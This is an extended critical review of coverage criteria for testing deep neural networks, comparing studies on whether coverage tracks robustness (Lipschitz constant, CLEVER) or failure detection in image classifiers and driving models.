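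Kim, Humbatova and colleagues tested how much the order of the inputs affects NLC by shuffling the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, 20 times each and recalculating the score for three networks. The highest and lowest scores differed by 0.8% to 4.2% of the highest on CIFAR-10 and by 7.5% to 10.42% on ImageNet. These gaps are too small to explain the results of the diversity experiment, where NLC differed between suites by a factor of two or more. But they could easily change the ranking of suites with similar scores, and a correlation study may compare many of those. Fixing the order makes the score repeatable but still arbitrary, so averaging over several shuffles would be safer.

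Another objection is that NLC has no upper bound, so a tester can't express it as a percentage of a goal or use it to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues had defended this choice by arguing that nobody can eliminate mispredictions, so there is no maximum to reach and developers should raise NLC as high as they can. They added that reaching 100% on another criterion is no reason to stop either, since NC can saturate early. That is a fair criticism of NC, but it doesn't help a tester decide when to stop raising NLC.

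Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also question how much of the information in the covariance matrix the sum keeps. They give two matrices for three neurons, each with variances of 4. In one, neuron 1 has a covariance of 1 with neuron 2, and neuron 2 has a covariance of 1 with neuron 3. In the other, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2 and neuron 2 is uncorrelated with both. The entries of each matrix add up to 16, so NLC is the same for both. They suggest using the determinant, which measures the volume that the outputs occupy and equals 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second. They point out that it takes more computation and has the same basic flaws as NLC when used to measure coverage. The determinant is also 0 whenever a single neuron never varies, or whenever the suite has no more inputs than the layer has neurons.

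Summing over layers also lets the last layer dominate the score. In every combination of network and dataset that the critics tried, that layer contributed more than 89% of NLC, so a score meant to describe the whole network mostly describes its final layer. Reporting each layer separately would avoid this, but it would make some test suites impossible to rank.

The rest of the critique concerns the experiments, where the evidence is less decisive. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues deny that noisy copies of 100 images are necessarily less diverse than the full test set. They compared average histograms of neuron activations and found that copies of 100 random images closely resembled the full set, while copies of 100 images from one cluster differed from it about 200 times as much. But two suites can have similar average histograms even if one contains many situations that the other lacks.

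They also tested the assumption that harmlessly perturbed images are weak tests. Of 101 mutants (networks with artificial faults), the ordinary test images detected 44 and the perturbed images detected 46. This difference is too small to show that the perturbed images are better, but it suggests they are not much worse. The critics' more general point is that a suite of rare failures may have low coverage for good reason. That objection applies to any study that treats higher coverage by adversarial examples as proof that a criterion is good.

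The critics concede that thresholds distort continuous outputs and that a criterion without parameters has real advantages. They call the image-mutation experiment properly designed and agree that NLC can be useful for guiding automatic test generation, where the aim is to increase a value rather than reach a target. They also think a continuous measure could be both monotonic and independent of test order, such as the volume of activation space that a suite covers, though it might be hard to compute and would not translate naturally into a percentage.

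## Coverage and robustness compared across many models

A coverage criterion that captures something about a model's quality should be able to rank finished models by robustness. Dong and colleagues tested eight criteria this way in a 2019 preprint, which became a conference paper the next year under a new title, *An Empirical Study on Correlation between Coverage and Robustness* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The conference version reports the same numbers but adds that, because the attacks work with decimal pixel values, rounding to the whole numbers that image files store may stop some of the altered images from fooling the model.

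### One hundred image classifiers

Dong and colleagues trained 25 seed models from four families. LeNet is a small early design, and VGG stacks many more layers in a plain sequence. ResNet adds shortcuts that carry a signal past several layers, and GoogLeNet runs filters of different sizes side by side. The team trained 14 architectures on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 11 of them, all but the three LeNets, on CIFAR-10.

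Dong and colleagues attacked each seed model with three methods. FGSM changes the whole image in one step, in the direction that raises the model's error fastest. JSMA alters the few pixels with the most influence on the output, and CW searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. For each attack, they added the successful adversarial examples to the training data and retrained the model. The 75 retrained models brought the total to 56 for MNIST and 44 for CIFAR-10.

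They then computed 25 metrics: the eight coverage criteria (NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, TKNC, TKNP, LSA and DSA), two robustness measures, and 15 measures of how the attacks and retraining went. The project took more than 6,100 GPU hours, about two thirds of which were spent calculating metrics.

### The global Lipschitz constant

One of the robustness measures is the global Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change. It is the smallest number L for which, for any two inputs x and y,

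|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × |x − y|

A higher L means that a small change to the input can have a larger effect, so higher values indicate less robustness. Dong and colleagues calculated it layer by layer. A layer with weight matrix W can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a factor ‖W‖, the norm of the matrix, and ReLU never stretches it. For a plain sequence of n layers, this gives

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₙ‖

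The product of the layer norms can be far higher than the network's true Lipschitz constant. For example, a network might have one input x and two hidden neurons that both compute ReLU(x), with an output equal to the first neuron minus the second. The output is always 0, so the true constant is 0, but each layer has a norm of √2, so the product is 2.

The error can grow with depth. If every layer has a norm of 1.5, the product is about 58 for ten layers and about 640 million for fifty. *Parseval Networks* (2017), the source of Dong and colleagues' formulas for convolutional layers, notes this exponential growth, and *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) derives an upper bound that also increases with width. In a comparison that runs from LeNet-1 to ResNet-101, the measure may therefore rank the models largely by size.

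Even the exact Lipschitz constant L would be a poor guide to robustness. It measures the network's steepest slope anywhere, even far from any real image, whereas *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) argues that a gentle slope around the actual inputs is enough. The constant also does not account for the network's confidence. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles both L and every class score, so the network still gives every image the same label.

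### The CLEVER score

CLEVER, short for Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, avoids both problems. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed it to estimate how far an attacker must move a particular image before its label can change. For an image x₀ that the network assigns to class c, and a rival class j, the calculation goes as follows:

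1. Define the margin g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x), the lead of class c over class j.
2. Draw random points within a distance R of x₀ and compute the gradient of g at each one. The size of the gradient is the steepest slope there.
3. Keep the largest gradient size from each batch of points. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has an upper limit, to these maxima, and take the limit as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant L.
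4. Calculate the score:

CLEVER(x₀) = min(g(x₀) / L, R)

The margin can shrink by at most L per unit of distance, so class j cannot overtake class c within a distance of g(x₀)/L. With a margin of 3 and an L of 6, the image is safe up to a distance of 0.5. Doubling the last layer doubles both numbers, to 6 and 12, so the score doesn't change. If the attacker may aim for any wrong class, the score is the lowest across all wrong classes. A higher score means more robustness. Dong and colleagues calculated it for three kinds of distance: the sum of all pixel changes, the Euclidean distance and the largest single change.

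For each image and rival class, Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 points, which meant computing 512,000 gradients. Dong and colleagues found this took too much computation for their GoogLeNet models, one of which took 12 GPU hours to score. They cut the sample to 50 batches and 50 images, so the scores for this family may be less precise.

Attack results partly support the CLEVER score. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the CW attack needed an average Euclidean change of 0.195, and the CLEVER score was 0.072. A defence called defensive distillation raised these figures to 0.285 and 0.130. However, a true lower limit on the change needed to fool a network can never exceed the size of a successful attack, and CLEVER exceeded it on 15% to 25% of images for Inception-v3, a large photograph classifier. For two other large networks, it did so on at most 4% of images.

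Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a step before a vulnerable network that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels per unit. The network is still easy to fool, but its output is flat almost everywhere, like a staircase. Random samples land on the flat parts, so the estimated slope is zero and the CLEVER score is very high. Strictly, the method does not apply to functions with jumps, but Goodfellow showed that replacing the jumps with very steep, narrow ramps has the same effect. Hiding useful gradients like this is called gradient masking. It can also happen by accident, through numerical rounding, and CLEVER does not detect it.

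Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is meant for designers who can see inside the network. A designer who knows about the rounding step can calculate gradients as if it weren't there. They tried this on a 121-layer network with one of two masking steps in front of it. For random rival classes, the average score was 0.356 without masking, 0.262 with coarser pixel values and 0.278 with JPEG compression, so masking no longer inflated it. This deals with masking that the tester knows about, but not with Goodfellow's point about silent failures.

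*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared CLEVER's slope estimates with results from a method that guarantees its results, and found the estimates about 1% too low on average. At one point in the training of one network, however, CLEVER estimated the slope at 127, which the guaranteed method showed was wrong. CLEVER's estimates at every other point in that training were below 4.

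Small errors matter little to Dong and colleagues, who only needed to rank the models. Gradient masking is a greater concern, because retraining on adversarial examples might flatten the gradients close to the training images. Weng and colleagues think that sampling many random points around each image probably avoids this problem. CLEVER is more informative than the Lipschitz constant, the other measure Dong and colleagues used, so its results deserve more weight.

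### Higher coverage did not go with higher robustness

In Dong and colleagues' main comparison, which used the original test images, neuron coverage correlated negatively with CLEVER on both datasets, with a tau between −0.16 and −0.29. A tau of −0.29 means that the model with higher coverage is less robust in about 65% of pairs of models. Neuron coverage did not correlate significantly with the Lipschitz constant.

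No other criterion had a significant correlation with either robustness measure on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, KMNC, TKNC and LSA also had negative correlations with CLEVER. The only positive correlation in the comparison was a weak one between SNAC and CLEVER on CIFAR-10.

These results count against the idea that models with high coverage are more robust, but they are too weak to show that such models are more fragile. Dong and colleagues calculated 64 correlations, using eight coverage criteria, four robustness scores (the Lipschitz constant and three versions of CLEVER) and two datasets. At their 5% significance level, about three of these correlations would look significant by chance alone, and the SNAC result could easily be one of them.

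The number of independent models is also small. With 56 unrelated models, tau must be at least about 0.18 in absolute value to be significant at this level, and with 44 about 0.20, which makes a value of −0.16 borderline at best. But three quarters of the models are retrained versions of the others. If the retrained versions added no information, there would be 14 independent cases for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10, and the thresholds would rise to about 0.41 and 0.49. The true thresholds lie between these extremes, so the study could also have missed a modest positive correlation.

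Many of the eight criteria are correlated, so they do not provide eight separate tests. NC, KMNC, TKNC, LSA and DSA correlated positively with one another. NBC and SNAC had a moderate or high correlation with each other, as expected from their nearly identical formulas, and little or a weakly negative correlation with the rest. The negative results for KMNC, TKNC and LSA on CIFAR-10 therefore partly repeat the result for NC.

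### Changes after retraining

Dong and colleagues also compared changes in coverage with changes in robustness. For each of the 75 retrained models, they calculated how much its robustness differed from that of its seed, and how much coverage differed between the original test images and a larger suite that included the adversarial examples. If coverage-based testing worked as hoped, adversarial examples that added more coverage would be associated with larger gains in robustness.

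They found no such correlation for any criterion. The only significant result was a negative correlation between the change in TKNC and the change in CLEVER on CIFAR-10. Its sign is slightly uncertain because the paper describes the change in coverage as the original suite's score minus the larger suite's. Taken literally, this would reverse the sign, but it may just be loose wording.

This experiment cannot establish the abstract's conclusion that "improving coverage does not help improve the robustness". Only successful adversarial examples went into the larger suites, so a seed model that resisted an attack contributed fewer images and probably less extra coverage. The amount of added data, the strength of the attack and the coverage varied together, and there was no control group to separate their effects.

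Some other measures correlated better with robustness. On CIFAR-10, gains in CLEVER correlated positively with every measure of how retraining changed the model's ordinary predictions. The correlation was moderate for the change in accuracy and for the rectify ratio, the share of test images that only the retrained model classifies correctly. Dong and colleagues infer that retraining helps more when it preserves what the original model could do. But the gains also correlated positively with the sacrifice ratio, the share of images that only the original model classifies correctly, which suggests that the models that changed more gained more. None of these correlations held on MNIST, where every model had to exceed 98% accuracy, which left little room for differences.

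The results were similar with Pearson and Spearman correlations but varied between model families. Correlations for GoogLeNet models often had the opposite sign to those for LeNet and VGG models, especially correlations between the properties of an attack and the gain in robustness. Dong and colleagues attribute this to GoogLeNet's wide layers. The less precise CLEVER scores may also have contributed, and some of the difference may be due to chance, since each dataset had only three GoogLeNet seeds.

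Two researchers from the study later helped develop *RobOT*, a testing method that does not use coverage. Wang, Chen and colleagues cite the lack of correlation between neuron coverage and robustness as a reason to look for tests that target robustness directly.

### How architecture affects coverage

Coverage can differ between architectures for reasons unrelated to robustness, and most of the pairs of models used to compute each tau have different architectures. Only 66 of the 946 possible pairs of CIFAR-10 models and 84 of the 1,540 possible pairs of MNIST models share an architecture.

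A later study shows how large the differences in coverage are. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, measured the coverage of ten LeNet, VGG and ResNet models with 5 to 54 layers. They did not measure robustness. These are some of their results for the CIFAR-10 test images:

| Model | NC, t = 0.45 | NC, t = 0.75 | TKNC, k = 10 |
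|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 82.5% | 48.2% | 26.6% |
| VGG-19 | 77.1% | 41.5% | 23.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 97.3% | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 95.1% | 71.8% | 46.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 58.9% | 23.6% |

The ResNets have much higher neuron coverage than the VGGs at both thresholds. Within each family, coverage at the higher threshold falls with depth, but at the lower threshold the deepest ResNet has the highest coverage. Li and colleagues summarise their findings as coverage falling with depth, but in their LeNets, tested on MNIST, coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rises from 23.8% with five layers to 67.1% with seven. The ResNets also differ in more than depth, since ResNet-50 has wider blocks than the two smaller ones.

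Li and colleagues also tried an adaptation of the aviation-style criterion, modified condition/decision coverage. The adaptation treats a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. In one version, 100 digits fully covered the five-layer LeNet, but only 67% of the six-layer model and 15% of the seven-layer one. Using 6,400 digits raised coverage of the seven-layer model to only 16%.

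(Some of the study's numbers need care. The TKNC of the five-layer LeNet falls from 96% to 29% as k grows from 5 to 35. By definition TKNC cannot fall when k rises, because a longer list of top neurons includes everyone on the shorter one.)

Differences this large can hide a relationship or create one. Suppose that within each family the models with higher coverage are more robust, but ResNets have higher coverage than VGGs and are less robust overall. Tau over all the models could then be zero or negative. A fairer test would be to train many copies of one architecture from different random starting points, calculate tau among those copies, and repeat this for other architectures. Dong and colleagues had four models per architecture, which is too few for this test.

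### Training a model to have high coverage

Another way around the problem is to change a model's coverage on purpose while keeping its architecture the same. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, did this by rewarding coverage during training. KMNC is unsuitable for the purpose because it moves in jumps, and training needs a score that responds smoothly to small changes in the weights. They therefore defined their own measure. For a neuron whose activations have the distribution a over an interval from l to u, with U as the uniform distribution on that interval,

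coverage = −KL(U, a)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. So coverage is highest, at 0, when the neuron uses all parts of its interval equally. The network's score is the average over its neurons. Training minimises the usual error minus ν times the coverage, where ν sets the importance of coverage. Piat and colleagues report results for ν = 100.

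They compared this with plain training and with adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples generated during training. The datasets were SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of images classified correctly. PGD takes many small steps and is a stronger attack than FGSM. The coverage attack changes an image only to increase coverage.

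| Dataset and training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | CW | Coverage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, plain | 95% | 34% | 24% | 27% | 92% |
| SVHN, coverage | 95% | 62% | 47% | 35% | 76% |
| SVHN, adversarial (PGD) | 93% | 82% | 88% | 90% | 93% |
| Fashion-MNIST, plain | 93% | 27% | 7% | 9% | 91% |
| Fashion-MNIST, coverage | 92% | 46% | 18% | 9% | 77% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial (PGD) | 86% | 85% | 91% | 90% | 83% |
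| CIFAR-10, plain | 82% | 20% | 13% | 14% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10, coverage | 81% | 40% | 28% | 14% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (PGD) | 79% | 69% | 71% | 74% | 82% |

Piat and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear correlation" between coverage and robustness and that coverage is not a relevant metric for measuring or improving robustness, but their results are more mixed. Coverage training roughly doubled accuracy under PGD and barely reduced it on unaltered images, which is the first sign in this line of work that raising coverage might help. But it had no effect against CW on two of the three datasets, and it made the models perform considerably worse under the coverage attack. Gains against FGSM and PGD without gains against CW could also indicate gradient masking, which Piat and colleagues did not test for.

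Adversarial training was far better against all three standard attacks, and adding a coverage term to it reduced robustness. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD fell from 71% with ordinary PGD training to 34% when the training attack also had to increase coverage. One likely reason is that the coverage term weakens the attack. PGD alone reduced the plain SVHN model's accuracy to 24%, but PGD with the coverage term reduced it only to 90%. This is some evidence against the theory that adversarial examples succeed by activating neurons that training left unused, since attacks designed to produce unusual activations reduced accuracy much less.

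Piat and colleagues report neither the coverage that each model reached nor a correlation coefficient, and they give a single figure for each combination, with no measure of spread over repeated runs. The Fashion-MNIST model with adversarial training did better under PGD than on unaltered images, which suggests that the attack was not working properly there, since an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The results also may not carry over to neuron coverage, because spreading activations evenly is a different goal from activating every neuron once.

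It is also unclear why an even spread of activations should be desirable. *NCCR* (2025) reports that images of the same digit produced very similar outputs on the same neuron in three LeNet models. If a neuron responds strongly to one digit and weakly to the others, its activations will be uneven because it has learned to distinguish that digit, and training it to use its whole range equally could weaken that ability.

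## Whether test suites with higher coverage expose more failures in image models

A coverage score may be able to rank test suites even if it cannot rank models by robustness. A tester usually has one model and must choose which images to test it on. If coverage works as intended, a suite with higher coverage should expose more failures in that model than another suite of the same size.

### An attack that also raises coverage

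To obtain suites with different coverage, Harel-Canada and colleagues modified two standard attacks, CW and PGD, so that they activate more neurons while trying to fool the model. For CW, the modified attack looks for the change δ to an image x that minimises

α × loss(x + δ) + size of δ + λ × Σ_l KL(activations in layer l, uniform distribution)

The loss is low when the model mislabels the image, and α sets its weight. The last term, a regulariser, is lowest when all the neurons in a layer are equally active, so minimising it tends to activate inactive neurons. Unlike the coverage term of Piat and colleagues, it compares the neurons in a layer on a single image. The weight λ ranged from 0, which gives the ordinary attack, to 100,000.

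The experiment covered eight models and three datasets: four classifiers of MNIST digits, two of CIFAR-10 photographs, and two networks that predict a car's steering angle from Udacity's driving footage. Each suite started as 100 images divided evenly among the classes. For the driving networks, the classes were 25 two-degree intervals of steering angle. Varying the model, attack, target layer, λ and other settings produced 2,095 suites, with more than 200,000 images in total.

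Harel-Canada and colleagues then correlated neuron coverage (NC) with three properties of a test suite: attack success (the share of images the model gets wrong), naturalness (how realistic the altered images look) and evenness (how equally the model's predictions are spread over the classes). Attack success and evenness each have 64 correlations, one for every combination of eight models, two attacks and four NC thresholds. Naturalness also has 64, from two measures on the four models that do not classify digits. They called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

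| Quality of the suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations of any strength |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenness of predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

From these results, Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising NC makes a suite worse in all three respects. For attack success, however, NC seems to have been a useless guide in this experiment rather than a harmful one. Of the 64 correlations, 33 are negative, 23 are positive and eight are missing, probably because the attack succeeded equally often in every suite. Tossing a fair coin 56 times would give a split at least as uneven as 33 to 23 nearly a quarter of the time. Only one correlation is strongly negative. Averaged over the models, the correlation lies between −0.08 and 0.10 for every combination of attack and threshold except CW at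 threshold 0, where it is −0.38, and the team considers that threshold unsuitable for comparisons.

### Whether the regulariser competes with the attack

The negative correlations may also be partly due to how the suites were generated. The modified attack minimises the sum of a term for fooling the model and a term, weighted by λ, that is meant to raise coverage. A larger λ therefore gives less relative weight to fooling the model. Average attack success fell from 65% at λ = 0 to 53% at λ = 1 and 35% at λ = 100,000. If raising λ also raises coverage, suites with high coverage will tend to have low attack success even if coverage has no bearing on failures. This would bias the correlation downwards, the opposite of the effect suite size can have.

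Correlating coverage and success only among suites with the same λ would fix this. Other settings also need to be held constant. For example, PGD used three different limits on how much it could change a pixel, and a looser limit could increase both coverage and success. The published correlations don't separate the effects of these settings.

Competition cannot be the full explanation, since 23 correlations are positive and about 23% of the suites fooled the model on every image. The regulariser also did not always raise coverage. On one driving network, the suites' NC at a threshold of 0.75 averaged 16% below that of the original images. Harel-Canada and colleagues also analysed suites from two older tools, *DeepXplore* and *DeepTest*, which do not use the regulariser, and found no strong positive correlation between NC and attack success in those suites either. But these tools had turned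 many driving scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angles as labels, so their suites are weak evidence about usable tests.

Generating tests by maximising NC increases coverage but misses some failures that the search could otherwise have found. The experiment is much weaker evidence that, between two suites obtained in some other way, the one with higher NC will expose fewer failures.

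### Naturalness and evenness

The evidence against NC is stronger for naturalness. One of the two measures of naturalness, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the altered images with the originals, using features from a large image classifier. A lower FID means more similar images. One suite had an NC of 0.29 and an FID of 0.10, while another had an NC of 0.33 and an FID of 2.96, so slightly higher coverage went with much more visible distortion. FID rose with NC in 24 of 32 correlations and fell in the other eight, so the team's statement that higher NC "invariably" increases FID is too strong. More than half of the naturalness results for PGD were not statistically significant. The way the CW attack is constructed is a problem here too, because a larger λ puts less weight on keeping the change small.

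Evenness comes from ecology, where it describes how equally a population is divided among species. If p_k is the share of images that the model assigns to class k,

evenness = −Σ_k p_k log p_k / log(number of classes)

The evenness score is 1 if the model predicts every class equally often and 0 if it always predicts the same one. It describes the range of outputs that a test suite triggers. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that it is unrelated to fairness between social groups, which concerns how a model treats people who differ in an attribute such as gender or race.

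Only 21 of the evenness correlations are negative, and the average over the models is positive for both attacks at all four thresholds. This contradicts the conclusion that higher NC skews predictions. But the positive correlations are not much evidence in NC's favor either. Every suite starts out balanced, so if an attack fails on every image, an accurate model still predicts all the classes about equally often, and evenness is high. In all three cases where NC had a strong positive correlation with evenness, its correlation with attack success was negative (−0.52, −0.67 and −0.83).

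A separate experiment does show how maximising NC can skew predictions. In MNIST, images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of a 6. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise NC by about 40%. The model then labelled 45% of the images as 8s, because making a digit look like an 8 is an easy way to activate more neurons. (They give an evenness of 0.26 for this suite, which cannot be right. With 45% of predictions in one of ten classes, the formula gives at least 0.30.)

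They also question whether activating every neuron is a sensible goal. Suppose one neuron in a driving network detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single image containing both would activate both neurons, so a tester aiming only for full coverage could stop there without testing a stop sign on an empty road.

### Why high-coverage tests can find failures without coverage helping

Tools that search for inputs with high coverage find many failures. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) offers another explanation for this. Structural criteria divide a network's possible activations into small regions. In the paper's preliminary experiments, adversarial examples appeared throughout these regions, while natural images were very sparse.

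If adversarial examples exist almost everywhere, a search designed to find them will succeed whichever regions it visits. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the reported failures to the adversarial search rather than to high coverage. If they are right, replacing natural images with adversarial ones need not raise structural coverage, as long as the suite stays the same size.

### Equal-sized suites with different shares of failures

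A team at Tianjin University tested this on a larger scale and published two versions of the study. The earlier version, *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020), used nine combinations of model and dataset: six image classifiers, two driving networks and a speech recogniser. For each combination and attack, the team built 500 suites of 1,000 inputs, each with a random share of adversarial inputs, and then did the same with suites of 100 and 500 inputs. They correlated coverage with failures using Spearman's coefficient, which, like Kendall's tau, depends only on rankings but usually gives larger values.

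The five structural criteria (NC, TKNC, KMNC, NBC and SNAC) mostly had weak, negative or no correlation with the share of failures. SNAC had the strongest correlation, but it was above 0.4 in only a few cases. Surprise coverage based on LSA had a much stronger correlation on five of the nine models. Its correlation was 0.91 or 0.92 for LeNet-5 on MNIST, 0.54 to 0.71 for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and 0.69 to 0.97 for the driving networks and the speech recogniser. On two models for ImageNet, a much harder dataset, it was only −0.06 to 0.17.

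The later version, *Revisiting deep neural network test coverage from the test effectiveness perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), uses ten combinations, including a text classifier, and adds importance-driven coverage, which measures only the neurons that matter most to the model's decisions. Every suite had 800 inputs, 0% to 70% of them failures, and every classifier's suite contained all the classes.

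The team also repeated the experiment with suites drawn from only a tenth of the classes, which for CIFAR-10 means a single class. These are the correlations between coverage and the share of failures for the CW attack:

| Model and dataset | NC, all classes | NC, a tenth of classes | KMNC, all classes | KMNC, a tenth of classes | LSA-based, all classes | DSA-based, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
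| LeNet-5, MNIST | −0.05 | 0.72 | −0.94 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| LeNet-5, Fashion-MNIST | 0.08 | 0.86 | −0.82 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.94 | −0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | −0.03 | 0.63 | −0.75 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | −0.58 | 0.84 | −0.95 | −0.72 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | −0.16 | 0.67 | −0.51 | −0.53 | 0.51 | −0.49 |

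When all the classes are present, neuron coverage (NC) does not help identify the suites with more failures, and k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) is usually higher for suites with fewer failures. Yan and colleagues found that adversarial inputs tend to push neurons towards the ends of their training-time ranges. A suite with many such inputs keeps reaching the same few sections of each range and leaves more of the middle uncovered.

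NC correlates much more strongly with failures when the suite comes from only a tenth of the classes. A misclassified image of a cat may activate neurons that usually respond to dogs or birds. In a suite that contains only cats, those neurons add coverage, but in a suite with every class, real dogs and birds have already activated them. TKNC behaves much like NC, except on CIFAR-100, where it has little correlation with failures for most attacks, even in the restricted suites.

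Results outside image classification depended heavily on the kind of disturbance. For one driving network, NC's correlation with failures was 0.65 on images with blocked-out patches and −0.76 on images with changed lighting. For the text classifier, the correlation was 0.80 for KMNC and 0.96 for LSA-based coverage.

### Structural and surprise coverage as complements

Yan and colleagues also held the share of failures at 50% and varied the number of classes in each suite. Across the six image classifiers, the correlation with the number of classes ranged from 0.65 to 1.00 for NC and from 0.72 to 1.00 for TKNC. KMNC and importance-driven coverage also correlated positively, but much less consistently. Surprise coverage mostly had little or no positive correlation. These figures are less precise than they look because the team correlated ten median values, one for each number of class groups,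 and taking medians removes most of the variation between individual suites.

The team concludes that the two kinds of criteria complement each other, because structural coverage indicates whether a suite is varied and surprise coverage indicates whether it contains many failures. They suggest generating tests from one class at a time with NC, TKNC, KMNC or importance-driven coverage, then switching to surprise coverage once the results are varied enough. In a small trial on MNIST, a search guided by NC found more failures when its 200 starting images came from fewer classes.

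This is the best evidence in favour of coverage for choosing test suites, but the recommendation to use surprise coverage is sensitive to the upper limit on surprise. Both versions set this limit at the highest value in the data, so they discarded no inputs as irrelevant. When Chen and colleagues lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlation between LSA-based coverage and the share of adversarial inputs fell from 0.91 to −0.21 for LeNet-5 and from 0.68 to −0.86 for ResNet-20. A tester who lowers the limit to remove irrelevant inputs could therefore reverse the ranking of the suites.

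Results also differ between the 2020 and 2024 versions. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, with the same four attacks, the correlation between KMNC and failures was between 0.13 and 0.58 in 2020 but between −0.85 and −0.97 in 2024. For ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, the correlation for LSA-based coverage rose from slightly negative to between 0.51 and 0.81. The 2024 version mixed its test suites differently and replaced the team's own KMNC code with code from the criterion's inventors. Either change could be responsible. The 2024 version also leaves out the two ImageNet models, on which surprise coverage had failed, so its more favourable overall result applies mainly to simpler datasets.

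### Input diversity as an alternative

If structural coverage is useful mainly as a sign of variety, a tester could measure the variety of the images directly, without running the model at all. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tried this with natural images. They ran each image through VGG-16, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, and took the activations of a late layer as a list of features. If V is the matrix with one row of features per image, the geometric diversity of a suite S is

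G(S) = det(V Vᵀ)

This is the squared volume of the shape that the feature lists span. For two images whose lists both have length 1, it is the squared sine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 at a right angle, 0.03 at 10 degrees, and 0 if the lists are identical. A suite with duplicate images therefore scores 0, as does any suite with more images than features.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues also counted failures differently, because many misclassified images may have the same cause, and counting each one can overstate how useful a test suite is. They grouped each model's misclassified images by their VGG-16 features and by their true and predicted labels, and treated each group as one fault. To check the groups, they retrained two models on 85% of the images in one group at a time. The retrained models then classified 67% and 69% of the group's remaining images correctly, on average.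 For the first model, the average on other groups was only 28%, so the groups seem to correspond to partly separate problems.

The main experiment had six combinations of model and dataset and five suite sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, which makes 30 settings with 60 random suites in each. These are the numbers of settings in which a measure had a significant positive correlation with the number of faults found:

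| Measure | Settings out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| KMNC | 5 |
| TKNC | 4 |
| LSA-based coverage | 3 |
| NC, NBC and SNAC | 2 each |
| DSA-based coverage | 0 |

Across all the coverage criteria, 18 of 210 statistical tests were significant, when chance alone would produce about five. There may be a weak relationship, but it is too unreliable to help a tester choose between two suites.

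Geometric diversity had an advantage in this comparison because VGG-16 supplied the features for both measuring diversity and defining the faults. A suite spread widely over those features could reach more groups for that reason alone. To examine a related problem, Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped all the test images, including the correctly classified ones, and found that suites covering more of these groups did not contain significantly more faults. That makes a purely geometric explanation less likely, but a stricter test would define the faults with a different feature extractor or by hand.

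Coverage also had a significant positive correlation with geometric diversity in only 13 of 175 tests. This is compatible with the Tianjin team's results, because a random suite of 100 or more images from ten classes will almost always include every class, and more variety then adds little to NC.

### What separates the positive results from the negative ones

How well coverage tracks failures depends most on the type of input. In the Tianjin suites, most of the failures came from attacks, so a coverage criterion may have detected attacked inputs rather than failures. Chen and colleagues also built suites from natural inputs alone. In these suites, none of the 61 correlations between coverage and failures was above 0.4, and 45 were not significant. For LeNet-5, the correlation for LSA-based coverage fell from 0.91 to 0.12.

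Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to the small number of natural failures. LeNet-5 misclassifies only about 13 of every 1,000 test images, so random suites differ little in how many failures they contain. This explanation works less well for the ImageNet models. They misclassify about a third of their images, yet coverage had no useful correlation there either. Still, most random suites of 1,000 images for such a model would contain between 320 and 385 failures, a far narrower range than in the mixed suites. A better experiment would mix the roughly 17,600 ImageNet test images that VGG-19 misclassifies with correctly classified ones in different proportions. The share of failures could then vary from 0% to 100% without using attacked images.

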